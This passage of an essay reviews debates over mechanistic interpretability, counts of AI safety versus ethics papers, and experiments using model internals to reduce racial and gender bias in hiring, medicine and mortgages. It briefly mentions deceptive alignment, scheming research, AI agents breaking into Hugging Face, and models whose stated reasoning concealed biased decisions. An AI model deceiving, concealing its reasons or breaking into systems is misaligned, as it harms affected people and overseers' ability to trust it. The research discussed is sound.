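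Structural explanations need evidence too, and it is harder to get. Smart and Kasirzadeh attribute the spending gap to historical exclusion, poor access to care and underinvestment in Black communities. Obermeyer and colleagues are more cautious. Everyone in their sample had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the gap. They suggest that poverty makes it harder to reach a doctor even with insurance, and that discrimination and mistrust also reduce the care Black patients get. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors, and those with Black doctors took up more preventive care. Kusner and Loftus warn that quite different causal stories can fit the same data, so researchers need experiments and expert knowledge to choose between them. Researchers cannot intervene on the history of American medicine the way Wang and colleagues could knock out an attention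 head in GPT-2 small and see what changed.

The case is also an imperfect guide to large language models. Obermeyer and colleagues knew the software's target and could compare it with what the hospital wanted. The developers of a language model know what they rewarded in training, but they may not know what objective the model learned. This gives them a reason to examine the model's internals that Obermeyer and colleagues did not have.

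### The Baradian reading

Smart and Kasirzadeh keep mechanistic explanations and add social ones. Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026) make a more radical argument in *Emergent, not Immanent*. Drawing on feminist science and technology studies, they deny that a model contains a ready-made explanation for researchers to find.

They rely on the theorist Karen Barad, whose "agential realism" grew out of the physicist Niels Bohr's account of quantum experiments. When particles of light pass through two narrow slits, they build up a pattern of bright and dark bands, but the pattern disappears if the apparatus records which slit each particle went through. Bohr argued that what physicists observe depends on the measuring arrangement. Barad extends this point to knowledge in general, arguing that an observer, an instrument and the thing observed do not exist separately before they meet. In Barad's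 account, each measurement draws a temporary boundary between them, an "agential cut", which brings some things into view and excludes others.

Morreale and colleagues use this to challenge three assumptions they find in most research on explainable AI: that the thing to explain exists inside the model, that researchers can get at it, and that their tools and their own presence barely affect it. They argue instead that an explanation emerges from the model, the tools, the data, the people and the setting together, so one output can have several legitimate explanations. They imagine an interface for a music generator that lets users vary the prompt or the training catalogue and compare how the resulting "sacred" music sounds. Users might discover that the model associates sacredness with organs and choirs only when the catalogue includes songs from a particular region.

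Some of the critics' best evidence comes from mechanistic interpretability itself. In one published circuit, researchers grouped several features under the label "Michael Jordan", although some of them responded more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners. Researchers who trace circuits this way often study a simplified replacement that they know differs from the original model, then prune the resulting graph and name its parts. They make choices at every step, so the finished diagram reflects those choices as well as the model.

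This much is persuasive, and it also applies outside AI. Obermeyer and colleagues measured need partly by counting chronic conditions, but a patient who seldom sees a doctor has fewer chances to receive a diagnosis. Their count may therefore understate the needs of people who have trouble getting care. The researchers acknowledge that health has no single, precise measure.

The stronger claim, that no explanation exists before somebody produces it, is much harder to accept, because explanations can turn out to be wrong. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's experiment did not support the "cryptographic keys" explanation of GPT-2 small, even though the tools, the label and a reader's expectations all did. Morreale and colleagues themselves complain that a replacement model may not use the same mechanisms as the original, which makes sense only if the original has mechanisms of its own.

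Their proposal is more conventional than the philosophy behind it. They hold that an explanation becomes more credible when different methods repeatedly converge on it, and few interpretability researchers would dispute this. They also acknowledge that their framework is mainly conceptual and that they have not tested their proposed designs in practice.

### Replies from defenders of mechanistic explanation

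*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines mechanistic explanation in a way that seems to exempt the field from Smart and Kasirzadeh's argument. An explanation must be model-level, meaning it concerns the neural network alone; ontic, meaning it refers to things that really exist in the network rather than convenient fictions; causal-mechanistic, meaning it follows the process step by step from cause to effect; and falsifiable.

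The term "model-level" is meant to exclude the AI system, which consists of the network and the software around it, such as search tools and automated prompts. The definition doesn't mention society, but if it leaves out a chatbot's search tool, it certainly leaves out a hospital's budget. On this account, critics can't fault a circuit explanation for omitting unequal access to care, because that is outside its scope.

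The definition protects the field from the charge of error but narrows what the field can explain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that people usually deal with AI systems rather than bare models, and that mechanistic explanations have limited power when the relationship between the two is complicated. Their definition also leaves open which questions deserve an answer. They hold that the best explanation depends on the values and purposes of whoever wants it, and they call interpretability "a fundamentally socio-technical problem". They want social scientists involved mainly because explanations have to make sense to people, whereas Smart and Kasirzadeh's reason is that society helps to cause the outputs.

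In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue that the charge of incompleteness applies to much other work on explainable AI. This work takes an approach they call "divide-and-conquer", which tailors an explanation to each stakeholder, for instance by telling a rejected applicant what change to her application would have altered the decision. They value the approach but argue that such explanations never add up to an understanding of how a system works as a whole, which people need in order to predict its behaviour in new situations.

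Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, an image model that classified an apple with a label reading "phone" stuck on it as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted this. Researchers who studied the model's internals found neurons that responded to both images and written words, which made the error easy to understand and to anticipate elsewhere. Kästner and Crook ask readers to imagine a similar weakness in a system that scans for weapons at an airport. The passengers would bear the consequences, and an explanation tailored to each of them would come too late.

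This is a good answer to anyone who would replace mechanistic research with explanations for affected individuals. It is a weaker answer to Smart and Kasirzadeh, because the "whole" that Kästner and Crook want to understand includes nothing outside the system. They concede that mechanistic research cannot precisely predict every effect of using a model in a real social setting, though they expect it to do better than the piecemeal approach. It might not have done better with the healthcare software, since the bias came from a target that the software predicted well. Even CLIP's mistake has origins outside the model. Its developers trained it to match images with the text that accompanied them on the internet, which presumably rewarded it for reading any words in the picture.

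Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that the field's goals, applications and methods "do not exist in a vacuum". This is a limited concession, because it concerns the setting of the research rather than the causes of a model's outputs. A lab could fully agree, consult regulators regularly, and still explain each output by the weights alone.

### Mistaken or only partial?

One way to decide is to change either the software or the society in the healthcare case and hold the other fixed. If the developers change the target and American medicine stays as it is, most of the measured gap disappears. If the software stays as it is but Black patients get the same care as white patients with the same illnesses, g falls to zero and the gap disappears as well. The harm therefore depended on both the software and the society around it. An explanation that mentions only one is partial but can still be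 true. Smart and Kasirzadeh claim only that social structures partly explain a model's outputs, and they accept that structural explanations are not always useful.

Even "partial" may overstate what mechanistic interpretability could explain here, because the part it could have supplied was hardly needed. Obermeyer and colleagues found the cause by comparing scores with health records and by learning what the software predicted. They stress that independent researchers can seldom do this, because companies keep such details to themselves. Access to prediction targets and outcomes would do more to help someone prevent similar harms than a map of circuits would. The opposite is true for a failure like CLIP's, where the most useful clue was inside the model.

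The research becomes misleading when someone uses facts about a model to answer a question about social structure. For example, a hospital could tell a patient it had passed over that her score was lower because her medical costs were low last year. That might be accurate, but she could reasonably take it to mean that she was not ill enough.

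## Which harms does the research study, and whose?

Obermeyer and colleagues found racial bias in hospital software because they looked for it. Interpretability researchers also choose which harms to look for, and critics complain that they look for catastrophic deception by future models and leave bias against communities today to others.

The field's own statements make this complaint plausible, but it needs checking against researchers' papers, because they don't always publish on the problems they give as their reasons for working. Barez and colleagues argue that safety needs work on model internals, and their example of a failure that behavioural methods handle badly is deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review, lists lie detection among the field's uses. It also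 says that most interpretability researchers come from Western contexts and may miss important biases.

### What 2,182 safety papers mention

The most relevant count comes from *Whose Safety?*, which Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro published in November 2026. They collected 69,344 main-track papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, and analysed the 69,290 that had a usable abstract. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three cover language processing, and three, including FAccT, cover ethics and society.

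A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract as ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Silva and Oduro defined safety narrowly, as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A newer version of the model then read the 8,374 candidate ethics and safety papers more closely and discarded those in which ethics or safety was only a side note. This left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. For each paper, it recorded the main topic, the type of evidence, how the abstract treated race, and whether the abstract mentioned harm to people or social groups, even in a single sentence.

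The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it overtook the number of ethics papers. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities. Eight mentioned race, six of them only because it was an attribute in a dataset. Only 246 safety papers (11.3%) mentioned harm to people, and this share hardly changed as the field grew. Among ethics papers, the share was 77.8%. Another 37% of safety papers described no harm at all. The rest mostly described what models do, such as producing harmful outputs, without identifying who is harmed.

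The figures vary a good deal by topic.

| Main topic | Safety papers | Share mentioning harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 2% |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) | 422 | 22% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 17% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising models that outperform their supervisors) | 113 | 5% |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | 91 | 26% |
| Auditing and third-party evaluation | 13 | 46% |

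Interpretability is the largest topic and has the lowest share, at 2%, or about 15 papers. The share for the rest of safety research is about 16%.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the harms addressed by mechanistic interpretability papers alone. Sawant and Krejčí's systematic review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), recorded each paper's model architecture, technique, code and scale, but not which harms it addressed. The interpretability row above is the nearest substitute. It covers work that gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, which is close to what Saphra and Wiegreffe call the broad technical sense of "mechanistic".

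However, the sorting rules pushed the 2% down. Silva and Oduro instructed the model to file social bias in language models under ethics, unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem of frontier models. Explanations meant for affected people also went to ethics. A paper that traced the circuit behind a racial stereotype would probably have counted as ethics, so it could not have raised the figure for interpretability. Model internals were analysed in 37.6% of safety papers and 2.2% of ethics papers, or about 820 and 93 papers. Roughly one in ten of the papers that looked inside models was therefore an ethics paper, which weakens the contrast but does not remove it.

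The same sorting rules affect the finding about Black communities. If safety papers had named them as often as ethics papers did (1.8%), about 40 would have done so. None did, and chance is very unlikely to explain that. Some of the gap must come from the sorting, though, and the figures don't show how much. Silva and Oduro recognise the problem and offer three measures they call independent of the class labels. But one of these, how often safety papers mention race, depends on which papers count as safety papers. The wording of the abstracts is better evidence. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, whatever their class, only three used the vocabulary of safety to describe the racial harm.

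### Twenty-eight papers on catastrophe

In the same count, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) were mainly about catastrophic risk: 14 on scheming and deception, 11 on testing for dangerous capabilities, two on controlling models that may be misaligned, and one on biological risk.

The conferences accepted 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination, more than 60 for every one on catastrophic risk. That is hard to reconcile with the critics' concern that catastrophe has crowded out bias. The counts are also awkward for safety researchers, who justify studying model internals largely by the danger of hidden misalignment but in six years produced only 14 conference papers whose main topic was scheming or deception.

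The figure of 28 is certainly too low as a measure of interest in catastrophe. It counts papers only by their primary topic, so a paper on a probe that detects lying might well appear under interpretability instead. The corpus leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, where much of the work on hidden misalignment appears. It also ends in 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and gave researchers a new reason to study such risks.

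Even if the number were larger, most published interpretability research would probably still be about how models work. A researcher can work out how a network adds two numbers without considering harm to a particular community or to humanity as a whole. The criticism that the field prioritizes catastrophic deception over bias describes its stated motivations much more accurately than its papers.

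Abstracts are limited evidence for any of this. They are short and meant to attract readers, so a team may discuss race at length in a paper without mentioning it in the abstract. Naming a community is also different from helping it, as Silva and Oduro point out.

Some of the labels are shakier than others. To test them, a second language model repeated the coding on samples of the papers. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

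κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of papers on which the models agreed, and c is the share expected by chance. The models agreed 85% of the time both on whether an abstract mentioned harm to people and on whether safety or ethics was central enough to keep a paper in the study. But κ was 0.70 for harm and only 0.46 for centrality. Most papers passed the centrality test, so chance alone would have produced agreement on about 72% of them, compared with about 50% for harm. The total of 2,182 papers is therefore less certain than the share that mentions harm. One of the researchers also judged 131 cases in which the models disagreed, and agreed with the study's label in 96.

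### An earlier count with a broader definition

Kasirzadeh, who made the case for socio-structural explanation with Smart, has also reviewed the AI safety literature with Gyevnar. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) objects to the common idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. They searched two databases of largely peer-reviewed research for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search found 2,666 papers, and following the citations of 11 influential works added another 117. After reading titles, abstracts and then full texts, they kept 383.

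Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, where a system fails because its data are messy or unusual. The second most common was a lack of monitoring, which includes the difficulty of seeing inside a model and covers attempts to reverse-engineer networks. The rarest was undesirable behaviour, which covers agents that tamper with their own rewards and the few papers that discuss existential risk directly. They conclude that AI safety largely continues the ordinary engineering work of making machines reliable.

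Their review, like *Whose Safety?*, found that catastrophe takes up little of the published literature. It can't show whether affected communities get any attention, because the search terms did not include "fairness", "bias" or "discrimination". The reviewers also excluded papers whose contribution applied to only one area, which would probably have ruled out Obermeyer and colleagues' work on hospital software. The search closed on November 1, 2023, and by Silva and Oduro's count, 85% of the safety papers from 2020 to 2025 appeared in 2024 or 2025.

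All such numbers depend heavily on what counts as safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used a broad definition that includes robustness and explainability. Silva and Oduro looked up 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, and counted only 27.3% as safety papers under their own definition. The two teams agreed on 81.1% of the ethics papers. Any quoted figure about "AI safety research" should therefore come with the definition it uses.

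### The argument over priorities

Counting papers can't settle what researchers ought to study. Critics who want more work on bias stress that it is already hurting people, that it hurts some people more than others, and that those it hurts have little say over the systems involved. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes this argument about the global South and accuses wealthy countries of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

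Silva and Oduro go further, drawing on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he stood for all of humanity. They believe AI safety does the same when it classifies some harms as catastrophes and harm to Black people as bias. In their view, the distinction depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. They note that frontier labs' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for weapons, hacking and loss of control, and none for racial discrimination, though NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions.

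The claim about severity is overstated. Human extinction would be worse than any documented case of algorithmic discrimination, and it would kill Black people too. The critics argue more convincingly that discrimination is certain and extinction is not, and that a small group of people has decided how to weigh one against the other.

Safety researchers answer with scale, irreversibility and neglect. Suppose that a year of research would prevent a share s of a harm H that is already happening, or would cut by a share r the risk of a catastrophe of size L that has probability p. The research does more good on the catastrophe when

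p × r × L > s × H.

A very large L can make up for a small p. The title *Big bang, low bar* roughly expresses this principle; the paper replies to a *Nature* editorial that had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Irreversibility adds to L, because nobody can repair the damage or learn from the mistake. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, say that if superintelligent AI does pose such a risk, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly. Neglect raises r, since the first people to work on a problem tend to find the easiest improvements. The count of 28 papers on catastrophe gives some support to the argument from neglect, at least for conferences.

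Critics can reply that s and H are sometimes measurable, whereas p and r are guesses. Obermeyer's team and the maker of the hospital software changed what it predicted, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%, and nobody can report a comparable figure for extinction. The inequality also adds up harm regardless of who suffers it, and a critic may reasonably give extra weight to people who are already badly off or who never agreed to the risk.

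The weakest term for mechanistic interpretability is r, how much the research reduces the danger. Someone can accept that hidden misalignment is fairly likely and would be disastrous, and still doubt that studying circuits and features helps. The break-ins of 2026 gave people reason to raise p, the probability of hidden misalignment, but much less reason to raise r, because investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked from text rather than the model's internals.

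Harms on both sides can be irreversible. One comment in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which drew on the judgements of more than 270 experts, calls the centralisation of power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", since the companies that develop AI are often best placed to benefit from it. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does now could make other existential risks worse. If so, some work on present harms also counts towards the left-hand side of the inequality.

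### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

Some critics say that concern about catastrophe misjudges priorities and also diverts money, talent and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Roytburg and Miller call the result "deferred justice", in which fairness is postponed until speculative future risks have been dealt with.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this distraction argument from newspaper articles, interviews and blog posts. One premise says that talk of existential risk has four effects:

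- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves.
- It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to aim their bills at future systems.

The other premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. For each effect, the team asks whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anybody.

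They judge the argument "largely unsupported" and find most of its links weak. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco, usually by playing risks down. Companies do respond to present harms that embarrass them. Google, for example, took Gemini's image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. Politicians also act on present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

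Their analysis is useful because it forces the critics to say what causes what, but it has some weaknesses as a rebuttal. One of the team works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The Newsom example is also out of date, because in September 2025 he signed SB 53, a law that Silva and Oduro cite as part of a political shift towards catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that there could be some distraction. For instance, removing racist material from training data might be a high priority for someone worried about present harm but nearly useless against an existential threat.

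Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether headlines about existential risk make individuals less concerned about AI's immediate harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants saw headlines about existential risk, others saw headlines about immediate harms or AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. The existential risk headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants generally considered more likely. In the second experiment, they lowered ratings of how serious immediate harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result was borderline statistically significant, and the effect did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

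This is good evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which people have a fixed supply of worry, but it reveals little about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges this limit, noting that the experiments do not show how narratives about the future affect funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. A foundation with a fixed budget has less for one cause when it spends more on another, whatever its staff worry about.

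The conference papers allow a rough test of whether safety research has reduced work on ethics across the research community. While safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, ethics stayed between 5% and 7%, and the number of ethics papers increased from 318 a year to 1,213. Papers focused on race rose from 17 to 69. Safety therefore did not shrink this work, though ethics might have grown faster without the competition. At the machine learning and language conferences alone, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2%. None of these figures isolates the effect of interpretability. A doctoral student who spends five years on sparse autoencoders can't spend them on hospital software, but nobody has measured how many such students would otherwise have done so.

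### A concept of safety that covers both

Perhaps both kinds of harm belong in the same field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the Safety Conception, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and deploying AI systems. Bias, surveillance and economic harm count on the same terms as terrorism or a rogue AI. They contrast this with the Catastrophic Conception, which limits the field entirely or mainly to catastrophic risks from future systems.

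Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of safety would be best to have. They judge each candidate by whether it explains what existing safety research has in common and whether using it would reduce harm. They don't claim that safety researchers already use the word in the broad sense. Many researchers endorse something like the broad definition when asked, but then speak and act as though only catastrophes counted.

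On the first test, they point out that most technical safety work consists of experiments on current models and isn't specific to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because of what was in its training data, so the tools for studying one apply to the other. On the second test, they argue that a field that ranks projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent should prevent more harm than a field that excludes some harms from the start. They add that the narrow concept makes it easier for companies to talk about safety while resisting regulation of the systems they already sell.

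The obvious worry is that catastrophic risk would lose out in a field organised around harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority. The field would still favour work on catastrophes if that work prevented more harm than the alternatives, and if it didn't, the field should do something else. They suspect that it doesn't. The reply is sound, but it doesn't settle whether the inequality above holds, and people who disagree about p and r will still disagree within a single field.

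The best practical argument for merging AI ethics and AI safety comes from the harms that safety measures cause. Silva and Oduro found papers showing that toxicity filters, detoxification and alignment training harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. The researchers who found these faults in safety technology presented them as ethics research. Safety researchers may never hear of them, since Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations in their network of authors stayed within one field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want shared conferences and no separate "ethics" and "safety" teams at AI companies. They also want researchers who study toxic language to follow developments in mechanistic interpretability.

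A broad definition does not guarantee that affected people will get more attention. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's broad search found mainly research on noisy data and brittle classifiers. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, published by Tech Policy Press, Kasirzadeh wants the field to concentrate on risks that people can already measure while keeping unlikely catastrophes in view. Measurable risks may not be the ones that communities care about most. Silva and Oduro warn against using their results to argue for absorbing research on race into safety "on safety's existing terms".

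Some of the critics' concerns would remain outside even the merged field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that questions about power and legitimacy are not naturally questions about reducing harm, and that proposals for accountability aim mainly at justice for people AI has already injured. For example, an applicant challenging a bank's decision may care less about preventing future errors than about getting someone at the bank to answer her.

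## Has work on model internals reduced bias against particular groups?

Defenders of mechanistic interpretability could avoid much of the argument over priorities by showing that tools built to detect deception also help people harmed by biased AI. Researchers have tried using these tools to reduce bias in tasks involving biographies, job applications, hospital notes and mortgage decisions. The results depend heavily on the method and on how realistic the task is.

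### Professors and nurses

An early success came from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using Bias in Bios, a set of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could get every example right by learning only gender. It worked from the activations of Pythia-70M, a language model smaller than GPT-2 small.

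The team then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, and found that it had mostly learned to classify people by gender. To correct this, Marks and colleagues traced the circuit behind its answers, which contained 67 sparse autoencoder features. They read examples of text that activated each feature and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to the task, including one that responded to female-related words in women's biographies. They set those 55 to zero.

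| Classifier | Profession correct (%) | Answer matches gender (%, 50 is chance) | Profession correct in the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Baseline: concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The baseline classifier uses only how closely a text matches 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure". Removing features worked better, and it needed no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. But a developer could usually find some, and training on balanced data worked about as well. Marks and colleagues tied gender so tightly to profession partly so that gender bias could stand in for another problem. They mention the concern that an advanced model might learn to win its supervisors'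 approval instead of behaving well, because the two coincide in its training data.

Later teams improved the technique on the same biographies. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that more specialised autoencoders raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 76.0% to 88.5%. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way of finding the circuit that needs less computation and matched or slightly beat the original.

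The experiment also became a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, but the benchmark appears unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that at the standard setting, two of four autoencoders scored lower the longer they trained. When many features were removed, the score was negatively correlated with autoencoder quality on artificial data whose true features were known. Chanin advises researchers to stop using the benchmark. A high score on it is poor evidence that an autoencoder would help reduce bias, though these findings don't overturn the 2024 result.

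### Identical résumés, different names

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real résumés from IT workers and asked whether to interview each candidate, a decision that affects people's livelihoods. Every résumé appeared with names and pronouns suggesting a Black or White man or woman. The prompt also included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on equal opportunity.

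With a simple prompt, the instructions kept the average racial gap under two percentage points in all four open models. When Karvonen and Marks added text about company culture from Meta's careers page, the gap in one of them, Mistral Small 24B, grew to nearly 12 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, leading commercial models at the time, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

These gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones, and the smaller gender gaps generally favoured women. Deleting the diversity-related passages from Meta's text made little difference. The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. This is a good argument for studying internals that doesn't depend on concerns about scheming.

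### How the edit works

To find a direction for race, Karvonen and Marks ran a model on artificial decision scenarios, not résumés, and averaged its activations at each layer separately for White and Black people. Call the averages w and k. They subtracted one from the other and divided by σ, the usual spread of each activation:

d = (w − k) / σ

Rescaling d to length 1 gives the direction u. The product v · u measures how far a set of activations v lies along it. The neutral point is halfway between the two groups:

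b = ½(w · u + k · u)

While the model reads a résumé, the edit replaces v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

Since u has length 1, v′ · u = b for every applicant. If the White average were 3 and the Black average 1, every applicant's value would become 2. The rest of the activations stay the same. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender, at every token and in every layer. They only needed to know how the model's activations differed between two groups, not how the model used race, so the method is closer to steering than to circuit analysis.

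Averaged over the four instructions, with Meta's text in the prompt, the models recommended these shares of candidates for interview:

| Model | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% | 45.5% | 33.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% | 58.6% | 66.9% | 67.1% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2% | 85.1% | 86.5% | 86.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 79.1% |

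The racial gaps almost disappeared, while scores on a general test of knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. But the gaps narrowed in different ways. With Mistral, Black candidates' chances fell by nearly 13 points and White candidates' chances did not rise. With Gemma-3 12B, everyone's chances improved.

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in overall interview rates mainly to the correction of bias. That explanation fits the results for Mistral but not for Gemma-3 12B. Raising White candidates to the Black candidates' original rate would have increased Gemma's overall rate by about 5 points, but it rose by 13.5, so the edit seems to have made the model more lenient in general. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), which covers 67 behaviours in three models, likewise reports that steering one behaviour often changes others.

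Averaging also obscures some failures. Karvonen and Marks say that the remaining gaps were always below 2.5%, but they averaged over four instructions, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. An employer would use only one instruction, and the gap under a single instruction can be larger. Under the third instruction, the edit increased Gemma-3 12B's preference for women from 3.6 to 5.4 points. Under the fourth, it left the same model favouring men by 3.2 points. Each rate comes from just over 200 applications, so chance may explain some of this.

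Most usefully, the edit carried over to indirect clues. In another test, the résumés had no names but mentioned either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. The edit greatly reduced the resulting gaps, although Karvonen and Marks had derived its directions from other material. They report that an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, on smaller models, roughly halved racial bias but did not transfer well between prompts.

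Deleting names from résumés would be simpler for employers, but it leaves other clues to an applicant's identity. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) reports that models could infer ethnicity from the languages listed on anonymised résumés, and gender from hobbies and activities. Telling a model to ignore race also doesn't have the same effect as withholding it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such instructions partly reduced bias but made the model's answers less like those it gave when it didn't have the information.

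### Removing race from medical decisions

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, had much less success. They used sparse autoencoders with two Gemma 2 models to look for features that predicted from hospital discharge notes whether a patient was Black or White. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. The most predictive feature responded to words such as "African-American" and to conditions that are more common among Black patients, but also to cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

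The published labels were often unsuitable for medicine. A feature labelled as vehicle maintenance responded to heart valve replacements, so Ahsan and Wallace had another language model relabel the features using clinical notes.

They then asked the models whether particular patients might become belligerent. Strengthening the feature for Black identity raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening features for White identity changed that share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the models' explanations mentioned race. The association is disturbing, but the experiment cannot fully separate race from violence because the feature for Black identity also responds to violence.

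Finding the association was easier than removing its effects. When Ahsan and Wallace asked the smaller model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% were Black. Telling the model to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and removing the feature reduced it to 46%. For uterine fibroids, the larger model's figure fell from 99% to 84% with the instruction and to 73% with the feature removed. Ahsan and Wallace count lower figures as better without saying what the right share would be, even though fibroids are more common among Black women.

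On more realistic tasks, telling the models not to make assumptions based on race worked better than removing the race features that Ahsan and Wallace had identified. The models had to judge from a patient's notes whether there was a risk of a given condition, or decide whether someone in pain should receive medication. Removing all the identified features changed the models' preference between "yes" and "no" by at most 2.9%. The instruction reduced the racial gap in four of five tests and overcorrected in the other. In one of those tests, which closely resembled a documented harm, the larger model was less inclined to give pain relief to Black patients than to White patients with the same symptoms. The instruction narrowed that gap, while removing the features had almost no effect on it.

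Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be more entangled with clinical concepts in realistic cases. If so, removing everything related to race could also remove medical information. The choice of method may matter too, since Karvonen and Marks used a direction based on group averages rather than sparse autoencoder features.

### Mortgages and dialect

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a draft by two Bank of England researchers writing in a personal capacity, gives some support to that second explanation. The researchers tested Gemma-3 12B on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The model approved 27.27% of those with typically White names and 27.13% of otherwise identical ones with typically Black names. Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers found no feature for race. But when they added back the average difference between the two groups' activations,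 at forty times its normal size, nearly all of 32 approvals for White applicants became denials. Steering the opposite way turned few denials of Black applicants into approvals. In Qwen2.5-14B, another open model, steering worked better on decisions about Black applicants.

Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that auditors should test internals as well as decisions. Pushing the model's internals by forty times the normal difference shows what manipulation can do, but not how the model treats real applicants. The comparison with hiring is more persuasive because the same model, Gemma-3 12B, was even-handed about mortgages but had a 10-point racial gap in hiring when Karvonen and Marks gave it Meta's text. Passing an audit on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model would pass on another.

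The clearest success against a bias that disadvantages a racial minority involves African American English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compares ways of reducing bias against the dialect in six models. Steering beat both prompting and LoRA, a form of brief retraining, on every measure of bias. On one measure, based on the probabilities that models assign to text, steering reduced bias by 7% to 21% and LoRA by 3% to 10%, so most of the bias remained.

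### What the hiring edit leaves undecided

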